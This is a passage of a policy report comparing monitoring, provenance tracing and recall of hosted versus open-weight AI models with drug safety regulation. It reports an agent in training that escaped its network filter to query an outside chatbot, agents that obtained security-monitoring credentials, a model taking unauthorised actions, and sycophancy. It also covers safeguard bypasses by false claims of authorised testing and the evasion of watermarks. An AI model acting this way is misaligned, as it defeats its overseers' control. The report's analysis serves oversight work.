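Some flaws are almost impossible to find without the weights. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and other researchers studied the internal computations that produce models' refusals and discovered how fragile those refusals are. This was an important safety finding, but the tools that now remove safeguards also build on it.

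Many other flaws show up in ordinary conversation, and outsiders find those in hosted models too. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found just by talking to it that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In October 2026, Transformer reported that Claude would explain how to manipulate an election. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test of closed and open models on terrorism-related requests. The results were poor overall, and the altered open models had almost no safeguards.

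These examples suggest that open weights help most with finding flaws that are hidden inside a model or that appear after someone changes it. Bad behaviour in normal use may well be easier to notice in a popular hosted model, because so many people talk to it and the host can compare their complaints with its logs. This judgement is based on a few cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many serious flaws outsiders found first in each kind of model.

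Open access also has legal limits. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the researchers' way.

A more serious objection is that finding a flaw in a model is different from finding someone who misuses it. Irregular's results are a reason to expect attacks that use GLM-5.3, but they don't reveal any. If someone is using their own copy to write malware, researchers could study identical copies and never notice. A host has a much better chance of finding this person, as Anthropic found the fake-news writer who used 29 accounts. Open models can help defenders respond to an attack, but they don't identify the attacker. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face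 used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to contain July's intrusion.

### Tracing a model after someone alters it

When investigators find a harm, they may want to know which model was involved. Provenance methods are meant to identify it, but people often modify open models, usually for innocent reasons. They fine-tune them, *quantise* them (store the weights less precisely to save memory), *prune* them (delete some weights), or *merge* them (combine the weights of two or more models).

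| Method | What the investigator needs | How well it survives changes |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the model's text | A watermark planted before release, a detector and enough text | Mostly survives quantisation; fine-tuning and merging can weaken it |
| Planted fingerprint | A secret prompt from the developer and a way to question the suspect copy | Varies from complete survival to complete loss |
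| Natural fingerprint | The original model and the suspect copy | Pruning nearly erases some; others are stable |
| Family tree | Honest labels on download sites, or the weights of many models | Struggles with merged models and missing labels |
| Proof of training | Cryptographic records made during training | Covers only the training that someone recorded |

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. A host can add one while the model generates text, but anyone running their own copy could switch that off, so the developer of an open model has to build the pattern into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive all four kinds of change. Casper and colleagues cite that study as evidence that each of the four can make a watermark undetectable. *OpenStamp* (2026) cites it as evidence that watermarks remain detectable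 after quantisation, and its own tests on a Llama 2 model also found that detection remained high. Fine-tuning is harder for a watermark to survive. After a model is trained to follow instructions, its watermark can remain strong in general text but fade in its answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) says that no earlier work had directly tried to make watermarks in open-source text models survive merging. The researchers simulated merging while training the watermark, which made it consistently easier to detect after merging.

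Even a durable watermark would raise many false alarms in a large search, for the same reason that a host's misuse detectors do. *OpenStamp* measures detection with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. At that rate, a search of 100,000 scam emails could wrongly flag about 1,000. The detector would be more useful for checking a single email that other evidence already linked to the model. It would not help with a hacked server that contained no text by the model.

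A planted fingerprint is a secret prompt that makes the model give a particular reply. In *DNF* (2026), two extra rounds of fine-tuning reduced one method's success rate to 0%, while another method stayed at 100% and also held up well when the researchers merged models. But *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging quickly erased what seems to be a version of the second method. The studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Each paper also introduced its own fingerprint and reported good results for it, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

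Investigators can use natural fingerprints even if the developer planned nothing. They measure how similar the suspect copy is to the original model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several of these methods. After pruning, one older method detected almost no similarity between a model and its descendant, and another never scored above 0.58, where a score near 1 indicates a close match. Two newer methods, including the study's own, stayed stable. However, the suspect copy is difficult to obtain because it may be on a criminal's laptop.

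Family trees show which models descend from which. Most rely on what uploaders say about their models, and 10a Labs couldn't identify the original family for 6.3% of the pages it collected. Lin and colleagues filled some gaps by inference. For example, one model's page didn't say whether the model had safeguards, but it named a training dataset known to contain harmful content. They tested a random sample of 84 models they had classified as lacking safeguards, and all 84 lacked them. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origins could leave out such clues.

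Researchers can also reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair of 10a Labs' 3,471 altered originals would take about six million comparisons. Casper and colleagues note that current methods mostly assume each model has a single parent, which isn't true of merged models. Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model in a particular way. It still takes far too much computation for large models, and it would be more useful for checking a developer's promises than for tracing a crime.

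The UK AI Security Institute has rated methods for managing open-weight risks, but describes its ratings as best guesses by its technical researchers. The researchers think people can get around provenance methods "with some effort", but that the methods could still be useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. The institute expects the main barrier to be getting download sites to adopt them. Developers also seem slow to adopt them, since none of the technical reports Casper and colleagues examined for language, image and video models mentioned provenance.

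Even perfect provenance would identify only the model, and thousands of people may have identical copies of it. To find the person responsible, investigators would still need ordinary evidence such as payments, network records or a seized computer.

### How documented misuse came to light

People have misused open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such material online. In June 2026, Transformer found tools on Hugging Face for making fake nude images of senior American political figures, including a former member of Trump's cabinet.

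Researchers have found most of the text-based cases by searching for services that advertise themselves. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web apps built on models without safeguards. They found another 229 apps on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The services offered help with hacking, malicious code and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. The web apps breached the licences of at least a quarter of the models they used.

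10a Labs used a similar approach. One GitHub user, for instance, had published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both ran on the same altered model. Attribution was easy because the apps' own pages named the model. The method would miss anyone who didn't disclose which model they used. It also finds tools rather than victims, so a malware generator that nobody has used would count the same as one used in a hundred attacks.

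Özcan and colleagues report that people in China allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited it. They cite this as evidence that developers can do little to enforce such terms once the weights are public.

None of these accounts gives both the date a particular misuse began and the date somebody noticed it, so they can't show whether people discover misuse of open models more slowly than misuse of hosted ones. The dates that do exist could mislead. If someone uploaded a malicious app in mid-2024 and 10a Labs counted it in March 2026, the apparent delay of more than a year and a half would mainly reflect when 10a Labs did its search.

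The evidence for hosted models is only slightly better, because just one of Anthropic's five operations had enough dates to estimate a delay. Cases that nobody detected, which may include the longest delays, are missing from both sides of the comparison.

The time it takes to notice an incident is also different from the time it takes to identify the model responsible. In July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which would have worked equally well if the attackers had been running an open model on their own computers. OpenAI then identified the models from its logs. With an open model, investigators might never have learned which model was responsible.

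Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel worry in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse. The current evidence can't rule that out. A fair test would record, for one kind of harm such as a particular type of fraud, when the first victim suffered it, when someone first reported it and when investigators identified the model. Police forces and security firms could collect those dates for open and closed models, including cases where they never identified the model.

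## Stopping or withdrawing a product after a signal

After investigators find a signal, someone has to decide what to do and then apply the decision to the copies people are using. A company that can switch a model off in seconds may spend weeks deciding whether to. A developer that has published its model's weights may be unable to reach most of the copies, however quickly it decides.

### How often drug signals lead to action

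Every quarter, FDA publishes a list of potential signals from its database of adverse event reports. A drug on the list is under review, and FDA may still decide that it didn't cause the reported events. FDA warned in its list for January to March 2022 that an entry may also cover generic versions of the drug.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traced what happened to the 603 potential signals that FDA listed between 2008 and 2019.

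| Outcome by December 2021 | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had finished its review | 413 | 68% of all signals |
| FDA took some action | 322 | 78% of finished reviews |
| FDA changed the drug's label | 319 | 77% of finished reviews |
| FDA issued a public warning or other communication | 59 | 14% of finished reviews |
| FDA took no action | 91 | 22% of finished reviews |

At least 319 of the 322 actions changed the label. A confirmed concern therefore usually leads to new wording on the label, and patients can still get the drug. The new wording can protect them only if doctors read it.

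The study also checked how well published research supported FDA's decisions on signals from 2014 and 2015. It found relevant research for 57 of the signals FDA had resolved, and at least one study supported FDA's decision for 17 of them (30%). The Sentinel system had published relevant assessments for four signals, and none of those assessments supported FDA's decision. FDA may still have been right about the rest, because it may have had unpublished evidence, and most of the published literature consisted of case reports. A low standard of proof is easier to defend for a label change than for a withdrawal, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than the loss of a useful drug.

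### Why withdrawals take years

Regulators have often withdrawn drugs on weak evidence, but they have usually taken years to do so. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. In 71% of cases, case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal. The median delay between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and the middle half of delays ranged from one to 15 years.

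For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay before withdrawal was three years, which probably makes regulators look faster than they were. The study could include a drug launched in 2008 only if it was withdrawn by 2013, so the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs are missing.

Onakpoya and colleagues also found that the time from the first report of an adverse reaction to a drug's withdrawal was no shorter when that report came sooner after launch. This may be partly because a first report is usually a single case, and someone still has to find others or rule out a coincidence. By contrast, natalizumab's manufacturer withdrew it within months of approval, after three cases of a rare and distinctive infection.

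Withdrawals also rarely apply worldwide. Only 43 of the 462 drugs (9%) were withdrawn everywhere, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. Some of these drugs were probably never sold in many countries, but in other cases patients could still buy a drug that another country had judged too dangerous.

### Reaching the packets

Drug regulators use "recall" more narrowly than this report does, to mean removing or correcting stock that has already left the company. Often the drug itself is fine and the fault is in one batch. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means that any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely.

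The depth of a recall is how far down the supply chain it goes. A company might recall a contaminated injection from patients, but packets with a smudged label only from wholesalers.

The company traces faulty stock by its lot number, which identifies packets from the same production run. Its shipping records show which wholesalers bought that lot, and the wholesalers' records show which pharmacies did. Tracing often stops there, because a pharmacy may know who received the drug but not which lot each patient got. The pharmacy then has to contact everyone who might have a faulty packet, or rely on publicity.

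FDA's rules provide for effectiveness checks, in which the company contacts some or all of its customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. A company could contact every pharmacy this way while thousands of patients still had the tablets at home.

Restricted distribution should make recalls more complete, because enrolled pharmacies and patients are already on a list. It should help most when clinicians give the drug, as with natalizumab infusions, because patients have no supply at home. This is an inference from how the programmes keep records, and comparing how much faulty stock companies recover through restricted and ordinary distribution would be better evidence. A recall can't undo doses that people have already taken, and most of the patients who developed clots after the Janssen vaccine had received it before the pause.

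### What a host can do

A company that hosts its model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its customers. It can also choose a response that matches the problem.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | One customer's access | The same person's use of another account |
| Add a filter | Requests or replies of a known kind | Harmful requests that the filter doesn't recognise |
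| Restrict a function, such as web access | Harm that depends on that function | Harm that needs only text |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Behaviour that the latest update introduced | Faults that both versions share |
| Shut the model down | All use on the host's servers | Effects outside those servers, such as stolen data or malicious software |

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The updated model also reinforced users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

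| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to decide that something was wrong, and two more to finish correcting it. Changing the instructions reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback, which took a day because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults.

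OpenAI had let a small group of users try the update first, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and to its automated tests, none of which checked for sycophancy. The small trial failed mostly because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. A larger trial using the same ratings might have looked even more reassuring. OpenAI has since said that it plans to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, which could work better if the company asks them about more than whether they liked the answers.

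### Stopping a model in the laboratory

A company can be slow to stop even internal use, which should be the easiest kind to stop because no customers depend on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its closed environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

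OpenAI had announced stricter procedures a month earlier. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring tools were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run. The rule might have changed the outcome in June, when on-call staff let a test continue that later led to the Hugging Face break-in. In September, detection was well within the limit, but the run continued for about two hours after it should have stopped.

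In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that can cut off a research job much faster, stopping a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

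Control Room also refuses requests by default if it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, so an agent that disabled it would cut off its own access to the model. This is a sensible precaution, given that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July.

The 35 seconds is measured from when a person or the monitoring software orders a stop, so it shouldn't be compared directly with September's two and a half hours. Under the August procedures, an alert and a review could take an hour before that, in which case the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total response time. The system can't reverse what an agent has already done, such as uploading a malicious package. It covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, but 凤凰网 reports that the company has separate arrangements for taking down the models its customers use.

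A developer may also pause a whole programme instead of one job. In its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached that level, and noted that the policy is voluntary. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

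After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the model involved. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The eleven-day pause was short compared with a drug withdrawal, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it was long enough.

A halt can also be temporary. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that worked on long tasks and sometimes took actions its users hadn't authorised. The problems appeared while a limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. OpenAI stopped access, added tests based on what had gone wrong, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions. The drug natalizumab similarly returned to the market only through a restricted programme. In OpenAI's case, the small, closely watched release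 allowed the company to find the faults and act on them before the public had access.

### What delays a decision

Stopping a model that has customers also causes harm. A hospital may use it to draft letters, and a software company may have built its whole product around it. Some business customers choose a fixed version so that its behaviour won't change unexpectedly. If that version is faulty, rolling back the version everyone else uses won't help them, and the host has to withdraw theirs separately. A shutdown also costs the host revenue, which gives it a reason to ask for more evidence. Monitoring is expensive even when nothing is wrong, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* suggests how much compute a company may have to give up for it.

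A developer should prepare limited responses in advance, because if its only options are to do nothing or to shut everything down, it will probably do nothing for too long when a signal is uncertain. Suppose a signal has a 10% chance of being real, a real harm would cost $20 million a day, and shutting the model down would cost customers $5 million a day. The expected harm from waiting a day is $2 million, so a shutdown seems too drastic. But if a filter would prevent 80% of the harm and cost customers only $500,000 a day, adding it immediately would save $1.1 million a day on average, after subtracting its own cost. The host could then investigate with less at stake. These numbers are invented, and a host rarely knows the true ones.

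Some American politicians want to ensure that AI systems can be shut down. Stan describes two proposals in Congress that differ over who would decide. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also signed an order that asks officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks. The automatic stop that failed in September is a good argument for such checks.

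A government could overrule a company that was reluctant to lose revenue, but it would depend on that company for most of the evidence. Shutting down a large model may also be technically difficult, because it runs in data centres around the world, which engineers design so that no single failure stops the service. The developer may not control all of these data centres, so shutting the model down on its own servers could leave it running on a partner's.

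### Taking down open weights

A developer that regrets publishing its weights can delete them from its own page or publish a corrected version. It can also withdraw the licence, ask download sites to remove other copies, or ask hosting companies to stop running the old version, but these steps depend on other people's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that nobody can roll back an open-weight release, but thinks stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread.

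A Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 but soon took it down, explaining that the team had missed a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights, and some put copies back online. Microsoft hadn't found that the model was dangerous, so nobody had much reason to track down the copies. But the case shows that even a quick removal may come too late to stop a model from spreading.

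In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the site still hosted another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards from the same uploader, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

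Nobody has shown how many people kept copies of the deleted files, but someone who wanted a similar tool could easily find one on the same site. To reduce access substantially, Hugging Face would have had to remove a whole group of models and watch for new uploads. It would also have needed a rule for telling hacking tools apart from unrestricted models that people use for legitimate security testing.

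Withdrawing a licence has even less effect on someone who intends to cause harm. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, cannot be revoked for people who follow its terms. Other licences formally give the developer more control, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, given the alleged military use of Meta's models. The threat of a lawsuit might make a large company stop using a model, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal.

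A corrected release is more promising against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse. If a model tends to write insecure code, most programmers will want the better version once they hear about it, but the developer doesn't have their contact details and has to rely on public announcements and download sites to reach them. Someone who uses the model for fraud has no reason to switch. Even the new version may not hinder them, since the UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current safeguards based on fine-tuning within minutes, using a few dozen training examples.

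Hosting companies can do much more, at least for models too large to run at home. If a handful of companies serve most of a model's users, the developer could contact them, and they could switch their customers to a corrected version the same day, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But they may refuse, and a company that attracts customers by offering models without safeguards almost certainly would.

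### Harm after detection

The difference in harm between a rollback and a partial removal grows over time. Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times a day and 1 use in 100,000 causes harm, which makes 10 harms a day. If a host rolls the model back four days after the signal, 40 more harms occur and then they stop. If the model has open weights and removing it from download sites stops only 30% of its use, seven harms a day continue.

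| Time since the signal | Hosted model, rollback after four days | Open weights, removal after four days | Open weights, immediate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 40 harms | 40 harms | 28 harms |
| 30 days | 40 harms | 222 harms | 210 harms |
| 100 days | 40 harms | 712 harms | 700 harms |

Removing the open model four days sooner prevents only 12 harms, because the removal stops only 30% of its use. Persuading hosting companies to cooperate would be far more valuable. If their help raised the share of use that stopped to 80%, two harms a day would remain instead of seven.

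By the same arithmetic, early detection is worth more to a developer that can fully withdraw its model. If the host receives the signal and rolls the model back a day sooner, it prevents 10 harms. The open-weight developer prevents only three, because the other seven would happen anyway. Better monitoring and a better ability to stop the product therefore make each other more valuable, and a developer that invests in only one will get less from it.

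A partial measure can also prevent much of the harm before a full rollback. Suppose that the host adds a filter after one day, which stops 80% of the harm until the rollback on day four. There would be 10 harms on the first day and two on each of the next three, for a total of 16 instead of 40. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions for the same purpose, but it hasn't published how much harm this prevented.

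Assuming a constant seven harms a day is probably too pessimistic over long periods, because people move on to newer models. If use of the old model halved every 60 days after its removal, it would cause about 600 more harms in total, or about 300 if use halved every 30 days. This supports the UK AI Security Institute's suggestion that developers should make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one. Replacement would work less well if people used the old model because it lacked safeguards.

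Some harms happen too fast for a daily rate to be useful. An agent that has broken into a company's network might copy its customer database in minutes, so cutting the response time from two hours to 35 seconds could prevent the entire loss. The same improvement would make almost no difference for flattery or bad medical advice spread over millions of conversations, because a rate of 10 harms a day means fewer than one expected harm in two hours.

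### When nobody can cut off the users

A provider that can stop a hosted model can also stop it by mistake. On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed badly or failed for over four hours. OpenAI traced the failure to an internal change meant to collect more data on how its systems were running. OpenAI also reported that a scheduling fault on March 4, 2026 raised error rates for API customers for about 30 minutes. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer wouldn't have lost access to it in either case.

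A host's deliberate decisions can also cause problems. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 during July's break-in after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defending a network can require the same knowledge as attacking one, so a filter that stops attackers may also stop their victims, who may have only hours to respond. A host could reduce this risk by approving security teams in advance, but a company under attack for the first time might not have applied.

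The fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model is a reason for some users to choose it. A hospital might reasonably want a model that no outside company can suddenly change or switch off. But then nobody could correct a dangerous fault for the hospital either, and the hospital might never hear about the fault. Renting an open model from a hosting company is a compromise. The host can install corrections and keep logs, and if the host fails or withdraws the model, the hospital can run the same weights elsewhere.

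## When restriction moves users to unmonitored supply

A developer cannot monitor a hospital that runs its own model, though the hospital's reasons are innocent. Someone banned from a hosted model, or refused vetted access to one, can avoid monitoring in the same way. Restriction can therefore improve monitoring of the users who stay while pushing others towards suppliers that keep no records. This movement of users from a restricted supply to a different one is called *displacement*.

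### How many can leave before the gain disappears

If a share d of harms moves elsewhere, the overall capture rate is

overall capture = (1 − d) × r1 + d × r2

where r1 is the capture rate among those who stay and r2 the rate among those who leave. If everyone is equally risky, d is simply the share of users who move.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider captures 30% of harms before it restricts a model. It then captures 50% of harms among users who stay, but people able to investigate learn of only 2% of harms among users who leave. If 20% of users leave, the overall capture rate is still about 40%. The gain disappears once about 42% leave, because 0.58 × 50% + 0.42 × 2% is roughly 30%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harms if 60% leave.

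| | Harms | Capture rate | Harms seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| After, among those who stay | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| After, among those who leave | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| After, overall | 1,000 | 21% | 212 |

The provider's own records would show improvement, with 60% fewer harms on its servers and a larger share of those caught by its monitoring. But the total number of harms would be the same, and investigators would see fewer of them.

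The users who leave may also be the most likely to cause harm. A fraudster has much more reason to leave over an identity check than an accountant who uses a chatbot to draft letters. If those who leave are nine times as risky as those who stay, the gain disappears when only about 7% of users leave. If 10% leave, they account for half the harms, and overall capture falls to 26%.

The formula leaves out people who will give up instead of moving. Suppose that of the original 1,000 harms, 400 stay, 300 move and 300 never happen. Capture among the remaining 700 is about 29%, slightly lower than before, but the restriction has prevented 300 harms.

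### Weight-loss injections from other suppliers

Semaglutide and tirzepatide, which treat diabetes and obesity, show how large an alternative supply can become. American pharmacies may compound a drug (prepare their own version) when the approved one is in shortage. *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports* (Buntz, 2026) describes how shortages that began in 2022 let pharmacies sell copies of drugs still under patent. FDA declared both shortages over by February 2025, and its last grace period for compounders ended that May. In January 2026, Novo Nordisk, which makes the approved semaglutide, estimated that up to 1.5 million Americans were still using compounded versions. Novo is suing compounders and has an interest in a high figure, but even half that number would be a large market.

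These patients moved because of scarcity and cost, not because of a safety programme. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens to monitoring after people move than about how many would move because of a REMS.

Federal law requires adverse event reports from outsourcing facilities, which are compounders that register with FDA and can make drugs in bulk. It doesn't require them from other state-licensed pharmacies, so FDA thinks harms from compounded versions are probably under-reported. Empower, a large Houston company, runs both kinds of pharmacy, so its legal duty to report a reaction can depend on which part of the business made the drug.

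By mid-July 2024, FDA had reviewed 288 reports of adverse events linked to compounded semaglutide and 108 linked to compounded tirzepatide, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. By May 31, 2026, it had received 990 and more than 730. The increase could reflect more users, more publicity or more harm per user. Nobody knows how many reactions occurred, so the share that was reported is unknown. If, hypothetically, 1 in 20 of the 1.5 million users had a reaction worth reporting, there would have been 75,000 reactions, and the roughly 1,720 reports would cover about 2.3% of them.

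Even so, FDA discovered a problem particular to the compounded drugs. Patients were measuring their own doses from vials and getting them wrong, and some ended up in hospital. Buntz reports that American poison centres handled 22,966 cases involving this class of drugs between 2019 and 2025. Most were mistakes with approved drugs, but the centres have linked compounded products to tenfold overdoses caused by confusion over syringe units. People who leave the monitored supply still call for help when they fall ill, which keeps r2 above zero. After an AI-assisted fraud, the victim may also ask for help, but the person who used the AI won't.

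Online sales make it harder to establish what a patient took. FDA has found drug labels with the names of pharmacies that don't exist, or of real pharmacies that didn't make the drug. Some sellers mark their products "for research purposes" but give customers dosing instructions. A specialist quoted in Healio's *Societies take stand against off-brand GLP-1s over safety concerns* (2025) said that people can't tell from the advertisements whether a legitimate pharmacy is behind them. FDA sent more than 55 warning letters to online sellers on one day in September 2025, and another 55 in two batches in 2026. A patient who bought from one of these sellers could report carefully and still name the wrong manufacturer, much as misuse of a stolen API key can be recorded in a host's logs under the customer it was stolen from.

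### Drugs that are harder to get elsewhere

Restrictions on other drugs probably move far fewer patients to unmonitored supply. Natalizumab is an infusion given at authorised centres, so a multiple sclerosis patient who is refused it can't easily arrange the same treatment at home. Clozapine comes as tablets, but few people would want to take it without a doctor. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose modestly after the American programme ended, which suggests that the rules had kept some patients off the drug. Those patients probably took a different antipsychotic or none, so some missed a useful treatment, but few took clozapine unmonitored. These are inferences from how patients get the drugs, and a count of illicit sales would be better evidence.

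Semaglutide was expensive and in huge demand, and sellers offered what looked like the same product by post. AI models are more like semaglutide than natalizumab, because demand for them is enormous and anyone can download a substitute. The number of people who will accept the substitute depends partly on how much worse it is than the restricted model.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of leading open models by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had private models with those scores earlier, so the lag behind the strongest existing models could be longer.

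Other general measures give similar or somewhat larger gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a 4-month average gap from January to May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, estimates that they manage tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. But *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better show how a model handles new problems.

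In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open-weight models as 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, made their estimate in October using GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

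A low price can partly make up for weaker ability. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. V4-Pro was clearly weaker on this test, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt. That helps an attacker who wants to try simple break-ins on many targets, but not one whose attack needs a step the model can't do at all.

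### What attackers use

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and responded with advice to organisations in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers use software frameworks that were built for authorised security testing and guide a model through a break-in. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

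When users move to a reseller, the host can no longer tell who they are, but it can still block their requests. If they instead run a private copy of an open model, their use is hidden as well.

The victim can still notice the attack, however. The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect for now, although future ones may be stealthier. It also says the attackers aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. For such attacks, an attacker loses very little by using a model several months behind the best hosted one.

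Even so, many attackers have stayed with hosted models. The security company CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the web. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the groups mostly used versions of Claude between May and August, along with open DeepSeek models. They often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised testing. One group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. This is the clearest case in which restrictions didn't displace most of the use, probably because the groups could get around them without switching models.

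Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a larger set of exposed logs in which hackers relied mostly on closed models, in some cases apparently through compromised business accounts. But *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) explains that Cisco's researchers collected these logs from machines running cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. The logs would therefore omit hackers who had switched entirely to private copies of open models. CrowdStrike's sample is less biased in this way, but it contains only four groups, all careless enough to expose their own servers.

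Other evidence suggests that attackers are moving to open models. ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) says that criminals on underground forums now prefer open models without safeguards, which are weaker but more predictable. One forum member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". ReliaQuest sells security services, and forum complaints may not reflect what people use. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Nothing shows that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign moved to DeepSeek after Anthropic banned it.

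Users who lose access to a model can also buy it back through brokers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Rapid7 (2026) says most criminal AI services are built on commercial models or adapted open ones, so a buyer may not know which kind a service uses.

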